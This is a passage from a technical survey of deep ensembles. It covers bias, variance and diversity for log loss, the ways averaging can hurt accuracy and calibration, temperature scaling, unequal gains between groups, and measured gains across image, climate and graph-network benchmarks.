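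The measured bias was larger than the measured variance throughout, but all the networks shared one training set, so the experiment could not measure data variance. In the invented regression example, someone who has only training set 1 sees an average prediction of 11 and infers a bias of 1, while someone who has only training set 2 infers a bias of 9. The mean of the two estimates is 5, which is the true bias of 4 plus the data variance of 1. Gupta and colleagues prove that with log loss, too, estimates from a single training set on average overstate the bias and understate the variance by the same amount.

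They checked the size of this error by cutting CIFAR-10 into 50 sets of 1,000 images, and again into 20 sets of 2,500, so that they could measure the true values for training sets of those sizes. Estimates from a single set did overstate the bias, and bootstrap estimates overstated it less. With 20 separate parts of CIFAR-100 and a smaller network, the bias still appeared larger than the variance once the estimates included differences between the parts. This supports the ranking but does not settle it for networks trained on the full data.

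Based on this finding, Gupta and colleagues thought classifier ensembles might gain from reducing bias. They tried mixing networks of 28, 40 and 52 layers on CIFAR-100. The mixed ensemble had much lower bias but higher variance than ensembles of a single depth, and lower log loss than an ensemble of 40-layer networks with about the same number of parameters. Mixing widths also lowered bias, but not enough to beat a single-width ensemble of similar size.

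### Diversity as a third term

Wood and colleagues start from the members instead of the ensemble. If the members combine by averaging logits, the ensemble's expected log loss is

$$\text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

The bias and variance are those of the individual members, averaged over the ensemble, and diversity is the expected gain from averaging logits. For two networks, each equally likely to be A or B, with class 1 true, the noise is 0, the bias is 0.288, the variance is 0.112 and the diversity is 0.056. Adding the first three and subtracting the diversity gives the 0.343 in the table, up to rounding.

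When all members come from one training recipe, diversity equals the reduction in variance from averaging their logits, so it cannot exceed the members' average variance. When members come from different recipes, their central predictions may differ. The ensemble's bias is then lower than the members' average bias by the amount of that difference, and the same amount is added to the ensemble's variance. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined networks of different depths, although they averaged probabilities rather than logits.

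Wood and colleagues warn against treating diversity as something to maximise. They trained bagged ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units) and large networks (100 hidden units) to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the large ones had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble had the lower loss. For each network size, adding members did not change the average bias and variance, and the loss fell only because diversity rose.

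With averaged probabilities, the subtracted term depends on the true label, so Wood and colleagues call it "dependency" instead. In the table it is 0.021 if class 1 is true and 0.147 if class 2 is.

They also reply to the worry that averaging probabilities may raise the bias. The ensemble's expected loss never exceeds its members' average loss, so the fall in variance is always at least as large as any rise in bias. When class 1 is true, for example, the bias rises by 0.033 and the variance falls by 0.054. Gupta and colleagues had briefly made much the same point, noting that Jensen's inequality guarantees a lower total. The two papers agree on the mathematics, and the reply mainly removes the suggestion that a higher bias could leave the user worse off on average.

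### How far "ensembles reduce variance" holds for log loss

Averaging logits reduces only the variance between training runs on the same training set. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves a law of total variance for KL divergence that separates this part from the variance between training sets, as the squared-error version does. Averaging logits does not change the central prediction for any given training set, so the variance between training sets stays the same.

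For averaged probabilities, which the standard recipe uses, the phrase leaves something out. An unlimited ensemble of networks that are A or B with equal chance predicts (0.7, 0.3) every time, so its variance is zero. Its gain over a single network is the familiar Jensen gap, which now splits into two parts:

| | Class 1 true | Class 2 true |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing variance | 0.112 | 0.112 |
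| Gain from the change in bias | −0.069 | 0.182 |
| Total gain | 0.043 | 0.294 |

If class 1 is true, averaging raises the bias, which cancels more than half of the gain from lower variance. Averaging lowers the bias if class 2 is true, and this accounts for more than half of the total gain. Much of the larger gain on examples where the networks lean towards the wrong class therefore comes from lower bias.

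## Accuracy and calibration, which the inequality does not cover

People who use a classifier often care less about log loss than about accuracy (how often it picks the right class) and calibration (whether predictions it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time). Averaging usually improves accuracy and often improves calibration, but Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee either improvement.

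### How averaging can turn a right answer into a wrong one

A classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and its classification error on an example is 0 if that class is right and 1 if it is wrong. With two classes, the error is a step function of the true class's probability, equal to 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it.

The inequality requires a convex loss, and classification error is a step function of the predicted probability, which is not convex. Suppose three members give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40 in a two-class problem. One member in three is right, so their mean error is 0.667. Their average is 0.45, so the ensemble picks the wrong class and its error is 1. Log loss still improves, from a mean of 0.810 for the members to 0.799 for the ensemble.

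Averaging can also make the ensemble right when most members are wrong. If there are two classes and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, two members are wrong, but the average is 0.6 and the ensemble is right.

Mattei and Garreau prove how an ensemble's expected accuracy on a single input changes as members are added. If the average of infinitely many networks from the same training recipe picks the right class, expected accuracy rises with every added member once the ensemble is large enough. If that infinite ensemble gives the true class the lowest probability of all, expected accuracy eventually falls with every added member. The proof needs some regularity conditions on how the predictions vary between runs. With more than two classes, it does not cover inputs on which the infinite ensemble is wrong but ranks the true class above some other class.

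In their skin-lesion experiment, log loss fell steadily as the number of averaged passes grew, but accuracy over the whole test set of 443 images followed no clear pattern. Accuracy rose on the images that the infinite ensemble classified correctly and fell on the rest. All the passes came from one network, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test deep ensembles directly.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

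Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the best-known argument that groups decide better than individuals. If jurors decide independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 64.8% of the time and a jury of five 68.3%. When each juror is right only 40% of the time, a jury of three is right 35.2% of the time and a jury of five 31.7%.

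Condorcet noticed that the rule fails for juries of even size. Two jurors who are each right 60% of the time agree on the right verdict only 36% of the time and split 48% of the time, so adding a second juror lowers accuracy if a tie counts as a mistake. Mattei and Garreau show that letting jurors abstain restores steady improvement for large juries. Averaged softmax probabilities almost never tie, so this problem rarely arises for deep ensembles.

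For a fixed input and training set, separately trained networks are independent draws, as the theorem requires. But the chance that a network is right varies between inputs. Suppose each network is right with probability 0.9 on the easy 70% of inputs and 0.2 on the hard 30%.

| Networks voting | Accuracy on easy inputs | Accuracy on hard inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.690 |
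| 3 | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.058 | 0.711 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

Voting improves accuracy on easy inputs and reduces it on hard ones. Overall accuracy rises and then falls as the ensemble grows, which may be why the skin-lesion curve had no clear direction.

### Why accuracy usually rises anyway

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, looked for a condition under which ensembling does no harm. They studied majority voting, in which each member casts one vote for its top class. Voting usually gives the same prediction as averaging probabilities. But if there are two classes and three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 to the true class, the majority vote is wrong, while the average of 0.6 gives the right answer.

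Without further assumptions, a majority vote can make up to twice as many errors as its members do on average, because it can be wrong only where at least half of them are wrong. Suppose 51 of 101 members are wrong on the same 10% of inputs and no member is wrong elsewhere. The members' average error is then 5.05%, while the majority vote's is 10%.

Cases like this need many inputs on which slightly more than half the members are wrong, and few on which slightly fewer than half are. Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of members that are wrong on an input falls between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t, with a share of exactly 1/2 counted only in the second range. They prove that a competent ensemble's majority vote has an error no higher than its members' average. On held-out data, the condition held across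 the tasks they tested, with ensembles that included image classifiers, fine-tuned language models and random forests. Competence is sufficient for this result but not necessary. The invented test set above fails the condition, yet an unlimited number of voters still lowers the error from 0.31 to 0.30.

The size of the gain depends on how often members disagree relative to how often they are wrong. Let r be the rate at which two randomly chosen members give different labels, divided by the members' average error. The relative fall in error from voting is at most r. The vote can correct a member only where the member differs from it, and members differ from the vote no more often, on average, than they differ from each other. For a competent ensemble and K classes, Theisen and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

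$$\text{relative fall in error} \ge \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,r - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The lower bound is r − 1 with two classes and 1.8r − 2.6 with ten. The CIFAR-10 networks that Summers and Dinneen trained were wrong on about 10% of images and disagreed on 10.7%, so r is about 1.07. This makes the lower bound −0.67 and the upper bound greater than 1, so neither adds anything to the guarantee that voting does no harm.

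Measurements are more informative than the bounds. In six of eight settings, the gain rose almost linearly with r, with a correlation of at least 0.96. In the other two, the correlation was about 0.8. Networks that fit their training labels perfectly tended to have low r and small gains. For ensembles of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on seven small text tasks, r was below 1 on all seven. Bayesian ensembles, which do not fit the training labels exactly, had r above 1 and large gains. An engineer who has trained two networks can estimate r from them before training three more.

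### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

A forecaster can be calibrated without being skillful, for example by always predicting each class's overall frequency. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen class. ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

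Single networks are often overconfident, and averaging lowers confidence, so ensembles are often better calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles highly partly because of their calibration. But if the members are already calibrated, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

Suppose inputs come in four equally common types. Member F distinguishes types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4, and member G distinguishes types 1 and 3 from types 2 and 4.

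| Input type | How often class 1 occurs | Member F | Member G | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both members are calibrated. When F forecasts 0.7, the input is of type 1 or 2, and class 1 occurs 70% of the time. The average is 0.7 only for type 1, where class 1 occurs 90% of the time, so the ensemble is underconfident. Agreement between members with different information is extra evidence, which a plain average does not account for. The expected log loss still falls, from 0.611 for each member to 0.567 for the ensemble.

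Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the general rule for two classes. Let p be the forecast for class 1, and let y be 1 if class 1 occurs and 0 otherwise. They define

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and p(1 − p) is the squared error to expect if the forecast is right. DC is 0 for a calibrated forecast because the two match, positive for an overconfident forecast, and negative for an underconfident one.

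Let V be the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over inputs. By the earlier identity for the Brier score, averaging lowers the actual squared error by V. It also raises p(1 − p) by V, so DC falls by 2V. In the example, the variance is 0.04 for types 2 and 3 and 0 for the others, so V is 0.02 and DC falls from 0 to −0.04. So an ensemble whose members differ can be calibrated only if the members are overconfident on average.

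Under Rahaman and Thiery's definition as printed, a forecast is calibrated only if it equals the true probability for every input, so two different forecasts cannot both be calibrated. The argument works with the ordinary definition, which requires only that frequencies match the stated probabilities.

Wu and Gales (2021) argue in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated, in the sense that average confidence equals accuracy, the ensemble can be no more accurate than its members are on average. This holds for any number of classes. Each member's probability for the class the ensemble picks is at most its probability for its own top class, so the ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the members' average confidence. An ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members must therefore be underconfident.

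### What happens with real networks

Rahaman and Thiery tested this with ResNet classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-100. They fitted the temperature on held-out images when they used temperature scaling. ECE is in percentage points.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of the unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
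| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Unscaled networks averaged, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Averaging the unscaled, overconfident networks improved every metric. Averaging the scaled networks lowered log loss from 1.07 to 0.859, as Jensen's inequality guarantees, but made calibration about six times worse.

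Wu and Gales's argument accounts for part of that 13.2. The scaled networks were right 70.8% of the time with an ECE of 2.1, so their average confidence was at most 72.9%. The ensemble's average confidence could be no higher, but it was right 78.4% of the time, so its ECE had to be at least 5.5.

Averaging can harm calibration more when the training method lowers confidence. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. ECE rose from 7.3 for one network to 13.9 for an ensemble of 15, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432.

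### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. An engineer can fit a separate temperature to each ensemble member and then average, or fit one temperature shared by all members so that their average does best. A third option is to average first, then raise each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to 1.

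Scaling the members before averaging gives a different result from scaling the average. With a temperature of 0.5, members A (0.9, 0.1) and B (0.5, 0.5) become 0.988 and 0.5 for class 1, and their average is 0.744. Averaging first gives 0.7, which scaling turns into 0.845. In the four-type example, scaling the average with a temperature of 0.386 turns 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This calibrates the ensemble exactly and lowers its expected log loss from 0.567 to 0.509.

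Temperature scaling after averaging never changes the predicted class, but scaling each member before averaging can. The three members from the earlier example give class 1 probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.12, which average to 0.507, so the ensemble predicts class 1. If each member is first scaled with a shared temperature of 2, the average falls to 0.493 and the ensemble predicts class 2.

Rahaman and Thiery found that fitting a separate temperature for each member did worse than fitting one shared temperature before averaging or one temperature after averaging. The last two methods performed about equally well, and Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first because it is simpler. The best temperature for the averaged predictions was below 1 in all their experiments, so those predictions needed sharpening. The best shared temperature before averaging left the individual members slightly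 overconfident, as the DC formula requires.

Wu and Gales reached a similar result on CIFAR-100. For an ensemble of LeNets, a small, old design, scaling after averaging cut ECE from 11.6 to 2.2, while using separate temperatures before averaging cut it to 3.2. For Wide ResNets, both approaches cut it from 3.2 to about 1.9. Wu and Gales chose temperatures that minimised ECE, and for one DenseNet this raised log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature to log loss cannot raise log loss on the fitting data, because a temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can raise log loss on new data. The drawback of scaling after averaging is that log loss can rise as the ensemble grows.

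### Does log loss mostly reward better confidence?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that a fair comparison of models by log loss must first give each model its best temperature. A network that separates the classes well can have a poor log loss because its confidence is too high or too low, and fitting this one constant corrects that. Without this step, the comparison can rank methods in almost any order.

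In their main example, they gave each ResNet-50 in an ensemble a different random crop of the test image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This made the ensemble more accurate but worsened its unscaled log loss. After temperature scaling, the ensemble with random crops had a better log loss than the ensemble without them. Across their models, the correlation between log-likelihood (log loss with its sign reversed) and accuracy rose from above 0.86 to above 0.95 after scaling. To avoid setting aside training data, they fitted the temperature on half of the test set, scored the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated this with five random splits.

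In Rahaman and Thiery's table, the ensemble's log loss is 0.39 lower than a single network's when neither is scaled (0.782 against 1.17) and 0.30 lower when both are (0.770 against 1.07). Nearly a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from correcting confidence, which scaling could have done for a single network with little extra computation.

The objection doesn't affect the inequality, which compares an unscaled ensemble with its unscaled members. It also matters less to someone who will deploy the networks without scaling, since they get the full 0.39 gain. Anyone claiming that an ensemble is more informative than one network should scale both before comparing them.

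Ashukha and colleagues are just as critical of ECE. Its estimate is biased, and the bias can differ between models. A refined version they tested ranked methods differently depending on the number of bins. The rise from 2.1 to 13.2 is far too large to be such an artefact, but the difference between 1.88 and 1.82 in Wu and Gales's Wide ResNet results is not meaningful.

Later work mostly confirms that the ensemble should be calibrated, rather than each member. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compared separate with shared temperatures on images, molecular graphs, tables and news articles. On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature was better overall, but its benefits were often modest, and it worsened ECE on the graphs. Setting aside 1% to 5% of the data for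 fitting usually worked best, because a larger share left too little for training.

They had clearer success when they changed the rule for stopping training. They used the ensemble's log loss on held-out data, instead of each member's own, to decide when to stop, and this let the members train for longer. It generally improved the ensemble's log loss and accuracy, although it made the average member's log loss and calibration worse. Temperature scaling then added no significant benefit.

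The El Niño study *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* also found underconfident ensembles, but their members were slightly underconfident too at short forecasting ranges. Scaling both the ensembles and the members removed a shortfall in log loss and Brier score at those ranges.

### Unequal gains between groups

An ensemble can raise overall accuracy while helping some groups of people more than others. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks to predict age, gender or race from photographs of faces, and others to recognise chest X-rays with no findings. In every face task, the ensemble was 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than its average member. The gaps between groups narrowed in some tasks and widened in others, and the largest changes were increases.

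The clearest case was predicting whether a person was under or over 40, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points. The gap between men and women in the true positive rate (the share of real positives that the classifier finds) widened by 1.7 points, because the men's rate rose and the women's did not. False positives became rarer for both groups, more so for women. Neither group's error rates rose, so the harm was the wider gap between them.

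Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the effect to differences between groups in the average Jensen gap. These differences were large in tasks where ensembling changed the gaps between groups, and small in tasks where it did not. To test the explanation, they built a task of telling T-shirts from shirts, with two pictures in each input. One group's inputs contained the same picture twice, and the other's contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Members could rely on different pictures only in the second group, where their predictions differed more. Ensembling improved performance on that group and hardly changed it on the other.

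Within each group, as on any part of a test set, the ensemble's log loss is at most the average of its members' losses, but some groups can gain more than others. If the members' mean loss is 0.5 for one group and 0.7 for another, and the Jensen gaps are 0.1 and 0.02, the ensemble's losses are 0.4 and 0.68. Both losses fall, but the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.28.

Hardt post-processing, an established method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group, was the most effective remedy. It suited ensembles because they were better calibrated than their members on these tasks. For a single network, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, while the ensemble had a clear best threshold for each group. On the age task, the adjusted ensemble had gaps between groups no larger than the average member's and lost no accuracy. When Schweighofer and colleagues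 cut the allowed gap to 5 points, the ensemble maintained its accuracy while the single networks became less accurate.

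## Measured gains over a single network

By Jensen's inequality, the gain in log loss cannot be negative, but it can be small. In published experiments, the gain from averaging four to ten networks has ranged from nothing measurable to more than doubling the probability assigned to the true outcome.

### Reading a difference in log loss

Differences in log loss are easier to judge as ratios of probabilities. On test example i, let p_i be the probability that a single network gives to the true label, and q_i the probability that the ensemble gives to it. The difference between their mean log losses is

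$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{d} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

The number e^d is the geometric mean of the ratios q_i/p_i. If d is 0.18 nats, e^d is 1.197, so the ensemble gives the true label about 20% more probability than the single network does, as a geometric mean. The gain can be very uneven across examples. An ensemble that gives the true label six times as much probability as the single network on 10% of examples, and the same probability on the rest, also has a d of 0.18.

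Percentage changes in log loss are a poor guide to the size of a gain, especially in regression, where the loss depends on the units. Recording heights in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100 = 4.605 to every loss. A 10% fall from 1 to 0.9 then becomes a fall of less than 2%, from 5.605 to 5.505, although the difference is 0.1 in both cases. For this reason *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* reports gains as e^d, where d is the difference in log loss.

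### The original experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of up to ten Inception networks, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet. To check the 1 − 1/M law, the last column of the table lists the gains it predicts. Each prediction is twice the gain of a pair, which estimates the gain of an unlimited ensemble, multiplied by 1 − 1/M.

| Members | Top-1 error | Log loss | Gain over one network | Extra probability for the truth | Gain predicted from the pair |
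|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | | | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.092 | 10% | |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.123 | 13% | 0.123 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.150 | 16% | 0.147 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.170 | 19% | 0.166 |

The predictions are within 0.004 nats of the measured gains. By the same rule, an unlimited number of these networks would gain about 0.184 nats over a single network, or about 20% more probability on the correct answer. An engineer could have estimated nearly all of this from the first two networks.

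The regression experiments compared a single network with an ensemble of five on standard datasets, mostly over 20 random splits into training and test data. The networks were small, with one hidden layer.

| Dataset | Log loss, one network | Log loss, five networks | Change in probability density at the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.61 | 1.38 | +26% |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.06 | +17% |
| Boston housing | 2.55 | 2.41 | +15% |
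| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.11 | −1.20 | +9% |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.83 | +4% |
| Power plant | 2.82 | 2.79 | +3% |
| Naval propulsion | −5.65 | −5.63 | −2% |

The three largest gains are smaller than the single network's reported margins of error, which reach 0.40 for the energy data. The slight loss on the naval data is also well within its margin. That loss could occur even without noise, because the guarantee does not cover the merged Gaussians used here. The predicted means hardly improved. On the energy data, the root mean squared error fell from 2.11 to 2.09, so most of the gain in log loss there must have come from better variances.

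The paper's main comparison is with other methods, and it makes averaging look more powerful than these figures do. One of those methods, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units at prediction time and averages many passes through one network. On the naval data the ensemble beat it by 1.83 nats, but a single network trained the same way as the ensemble beat it by 1.85. On the energy data the ensemble beat it by 0.61 nats and the single network by 0.38.

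An ensemble can be overconfident when disagreement between its networks is the only source of uncertainty, because networks can agree closely about the mean of a very noisy quantity. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict only a mean and used the spread of those means as the variance. On the Boston data, this ensemble had a log loss of 17.28, against 2.55 for one network that predicted its own variance. On a dataset of songs and their release years, such an ensemble's 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

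On handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), log loss, Brier score and accuracy all improved as the ensemble grew, and ensembles beat dropout with the same number of forward passes. Adversarial training helped at every ensemble size on MNIST. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as members were added. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested the digit classifiers on images of letters, which belong to none of the classes. Larger ensembles spread their probability more evenly over the ten digits, as they should, while dropout still put nearly all its probability on one digit for some letters.

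### Corrupted images

The inputs a deployed network receives usually differ from its training data more than the test data do. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also used newsgroup posts, and advertising data in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

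Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, though on the images their lead in calibration appeared mainly at the stronger shifts. But on MNIST, an approximate Bayesian method was the worst on ordinary test images and the best when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the features were random.

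The benchmark also tested temperature scaling, a low-compute way to get part of an ensemble's gain from one network. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on unshifted held-out data. Scaling worked well on similar test data, but calibration deteriorated badly as the shift increased, and on the shifted advertising data the scaled network had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one. Scaling one network is therefore a much weaker substitute for an ensemble when the inputs change.

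Ovadia and colleagues found that growing the CIFAR-10 ensemble to 50 members helped, but that five gave most of the gain. The plateau came slightly later in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a benchmark of sleep-stage classifiers that averaged the results of 100 random ensembles of each size, drawn from a pool of 20 networks. Validation scores improved little beyond ten members, but the benchmark scored macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rather than log loss.

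*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeats the CIFAR-10 test and reports exact figures, including the largest gain in this section. It compares single ResNet-18 networks with ensembles of four, on clean images and on images at the strongest corruption level, using five random seeds. It also tests BatchEnsemble, a method in which the members share one set of weights and each rescales them with a few numbers of its own. BatchEnsemble needs 11.2 million parameters, against 44.7 million for four separate networks.

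| Test images | Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss | Extra probability for the truth | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | One network | 94.1% | 0.237 | | |
| Clean | Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 9% | 0.037 |
| Clean | BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 1% | 0.002 |
| Corrupted | One network | 55.8% | 2.545 | | |
| Corrupted | Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 137% | 0.176 |
| Corrupted | BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.357 | 21% | 0.008 |

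Disagreement here is the same entropy measure that Jain and Bates used.

On corrupted images the single network was right more than half the time, yet its log loss was worse than the 2.303 of a uniform guess over ten classes because it was so often confidently wrong. Averaging barely changed which class ranked first, but it gave the true class 2.4 times as much probability. The gap formula explains this gain, because members that are confidently wrong in different ways give the true class very unequal probabilities. The gain was ten times as large on corrupted images as on clean ones, while disagreement was only five times as large, probably because the disagreement measure ignores the label and corruption often leaves the true class with a low average probability.

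BatchEnsemble also provides a test of this explanation, because its members barely disagreed. It gained almost nothing on clean images. On corrupted images its loss was 0.19 lower than the single network's, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and almost never chose different classes. They note that earlier work reported better results for BatchEnsemble, and attribute much of the difference to that work's larger networks and longer training.

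### El Niño forecasts in a changing climate

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* examined a more natural shift than corrupted photographs, using climate simulations that run from 1850 to the end of the twenty-first century under a high-emissions scenario. Each network received three months of sea-surface temperatures, ocean heat content and winds, and forecast which of four phases between La Niña and El Niño would hold in each of the next 24 months. The networks were trained on 20 simulations and tested on 25 others.

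On data from 1850 to 1949, each ensemble of 100 networks had better log loss, Brier score and accuracy than any of its members, averaged over the 24 forecasting ranges. At ranges within three months, the ensemble was more accurate than its best member, but the best member had a lower log loss, partly because each network had to learn all 24 ranges at once. With separate networks for each of four ranges, ensembles of ten beat their best member at all four.

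The inputs were deviations from the average of all the simulations, which removed the general warming. The remaining changes in variability, such as larger swings in ocean heat in the western tropical Pacific, were enough to harm the forecasts. The members' mean loss began to rise in the early to middle decades of this century. From about 2040 the members disagreed more, and the Jensen gap widened with their disagreement. Both effects were stronger in networks whose training data stopped in 1949 or 2024 than in networks trained on the whole period. The ensemble's forecasts therefore also got worse, but more slowly than its average member's.

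A single network would have given little warning that its forecasts were getting worse. At ranges beyond about ten months, the average network became slightly more confident as its forecasts deteriorated. Disagreement among the networks rose, but it only roughly tracked the increase in loss. Disagreement increased most at short ranges, while loss increased proportionally more at ranges of about five to ten months.

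### Graph neural networks

The smallest gains come from networks that work on graphs. A message-passing network repeatedly updates each node, such as a paper in a citation network or an atom in a molecule, by combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* compared single networks with ensembles of five on eight datasets, with ten runs of each.

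| Dataset | Task | Log loss, one network | Log loss, five networks | Extra probability for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.0% |
| MolHIV | Classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Tolokers2 | Classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| Cora | Classification | 0.612 | 0.600 | 1.2% |
| QM9, 5% of the data | Regression | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |
| Artnetviews | Regression | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
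| Chameleon | Regression | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13% |
| PEMS | Regression | 2.51 | 2.39 | 13% |

The study summarises its main gains as under 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, with a peak of roughly 14% on Chameleon. It compares these with gains of roughly 20% in the image benchmarks it cites. That comparison is reasonable, but gains on image benchmarks vary widely. An ensemble of five networks gained 16% on ImageNet, an ensemble of four gained 9% on clean CIFAR-10, and Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 ensemble gained 47% before temperature scaling and 35% after it. The graph classifiers gained very little even compared with the 9% on CIFAR-10.

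On PEMS, a dataset of traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble's 13% gain over a single neural network is no reason to use it. A constant forecast, which gives every road the same Gaussian, had a log loss of 1.37. The single neural network did far worse because it was overconfident, and most of the overconfidence remained after averaging five of them.

Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five, as the 1 − 1/M law predicts. Ensembling also gained little on shifted data. For two datasets, the study trained on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes with tightly connected ones. Accuracy fell sharply, and the share of variance explained on Artnetviews dropped from 0.60 to 0.36, but the ensemble's gain stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2. A shift widens the Jensen gap only if it makes the members disagree more.

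We can infer how close the members were from the measured gain, using the formula for two members whose probabilities for the truth differ by a factor r. A gain of 0.4% requires a typical r of only about 1.2, as when one network gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.6. A gain of 20% requires an r of about 3.4. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the members share. On CiteSeer, the calibration error was 14.2 percentage points for the single network and 14.1 for the ensemble.

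In regression, the study also tested whether the gain came from better means or better variances by pairing the ensemble's averaged mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9, this hybrid had nearly the same log loss as the full ensemble, so the gain came almost entirely from the mean. This is the reverse of the 2017-era energy result, where the mean hardly changed.

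### Why the graph networks agree

The study's explanation is that message passing makes neighbouring nodes' predictions similar. All members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members cannot drift far apart in between. To make this precise, define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the two nodes' predictions. Suppose the networks fit the labelled nodes exactly and their average energy is at most ρ. Then

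$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here V is the variance of the predictions between training runs, summed over nodes, and E_min is the lowest possible energy for predictions that match the labels. The number λ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled nodes well to the labelled ones.

A row of three nodes shows why. The outer two have labels 0 and 1, and a network predicts m for the middle one. The energy is m² + (1 − m)², which equals 0.5 + 2(m − 0.5)², so E_min is 0.5 and λ is 2. If the average energy is at most 0.6, the variance of m between runs is at most 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the average energy can reach 1, the variance can be as high as 0.25.

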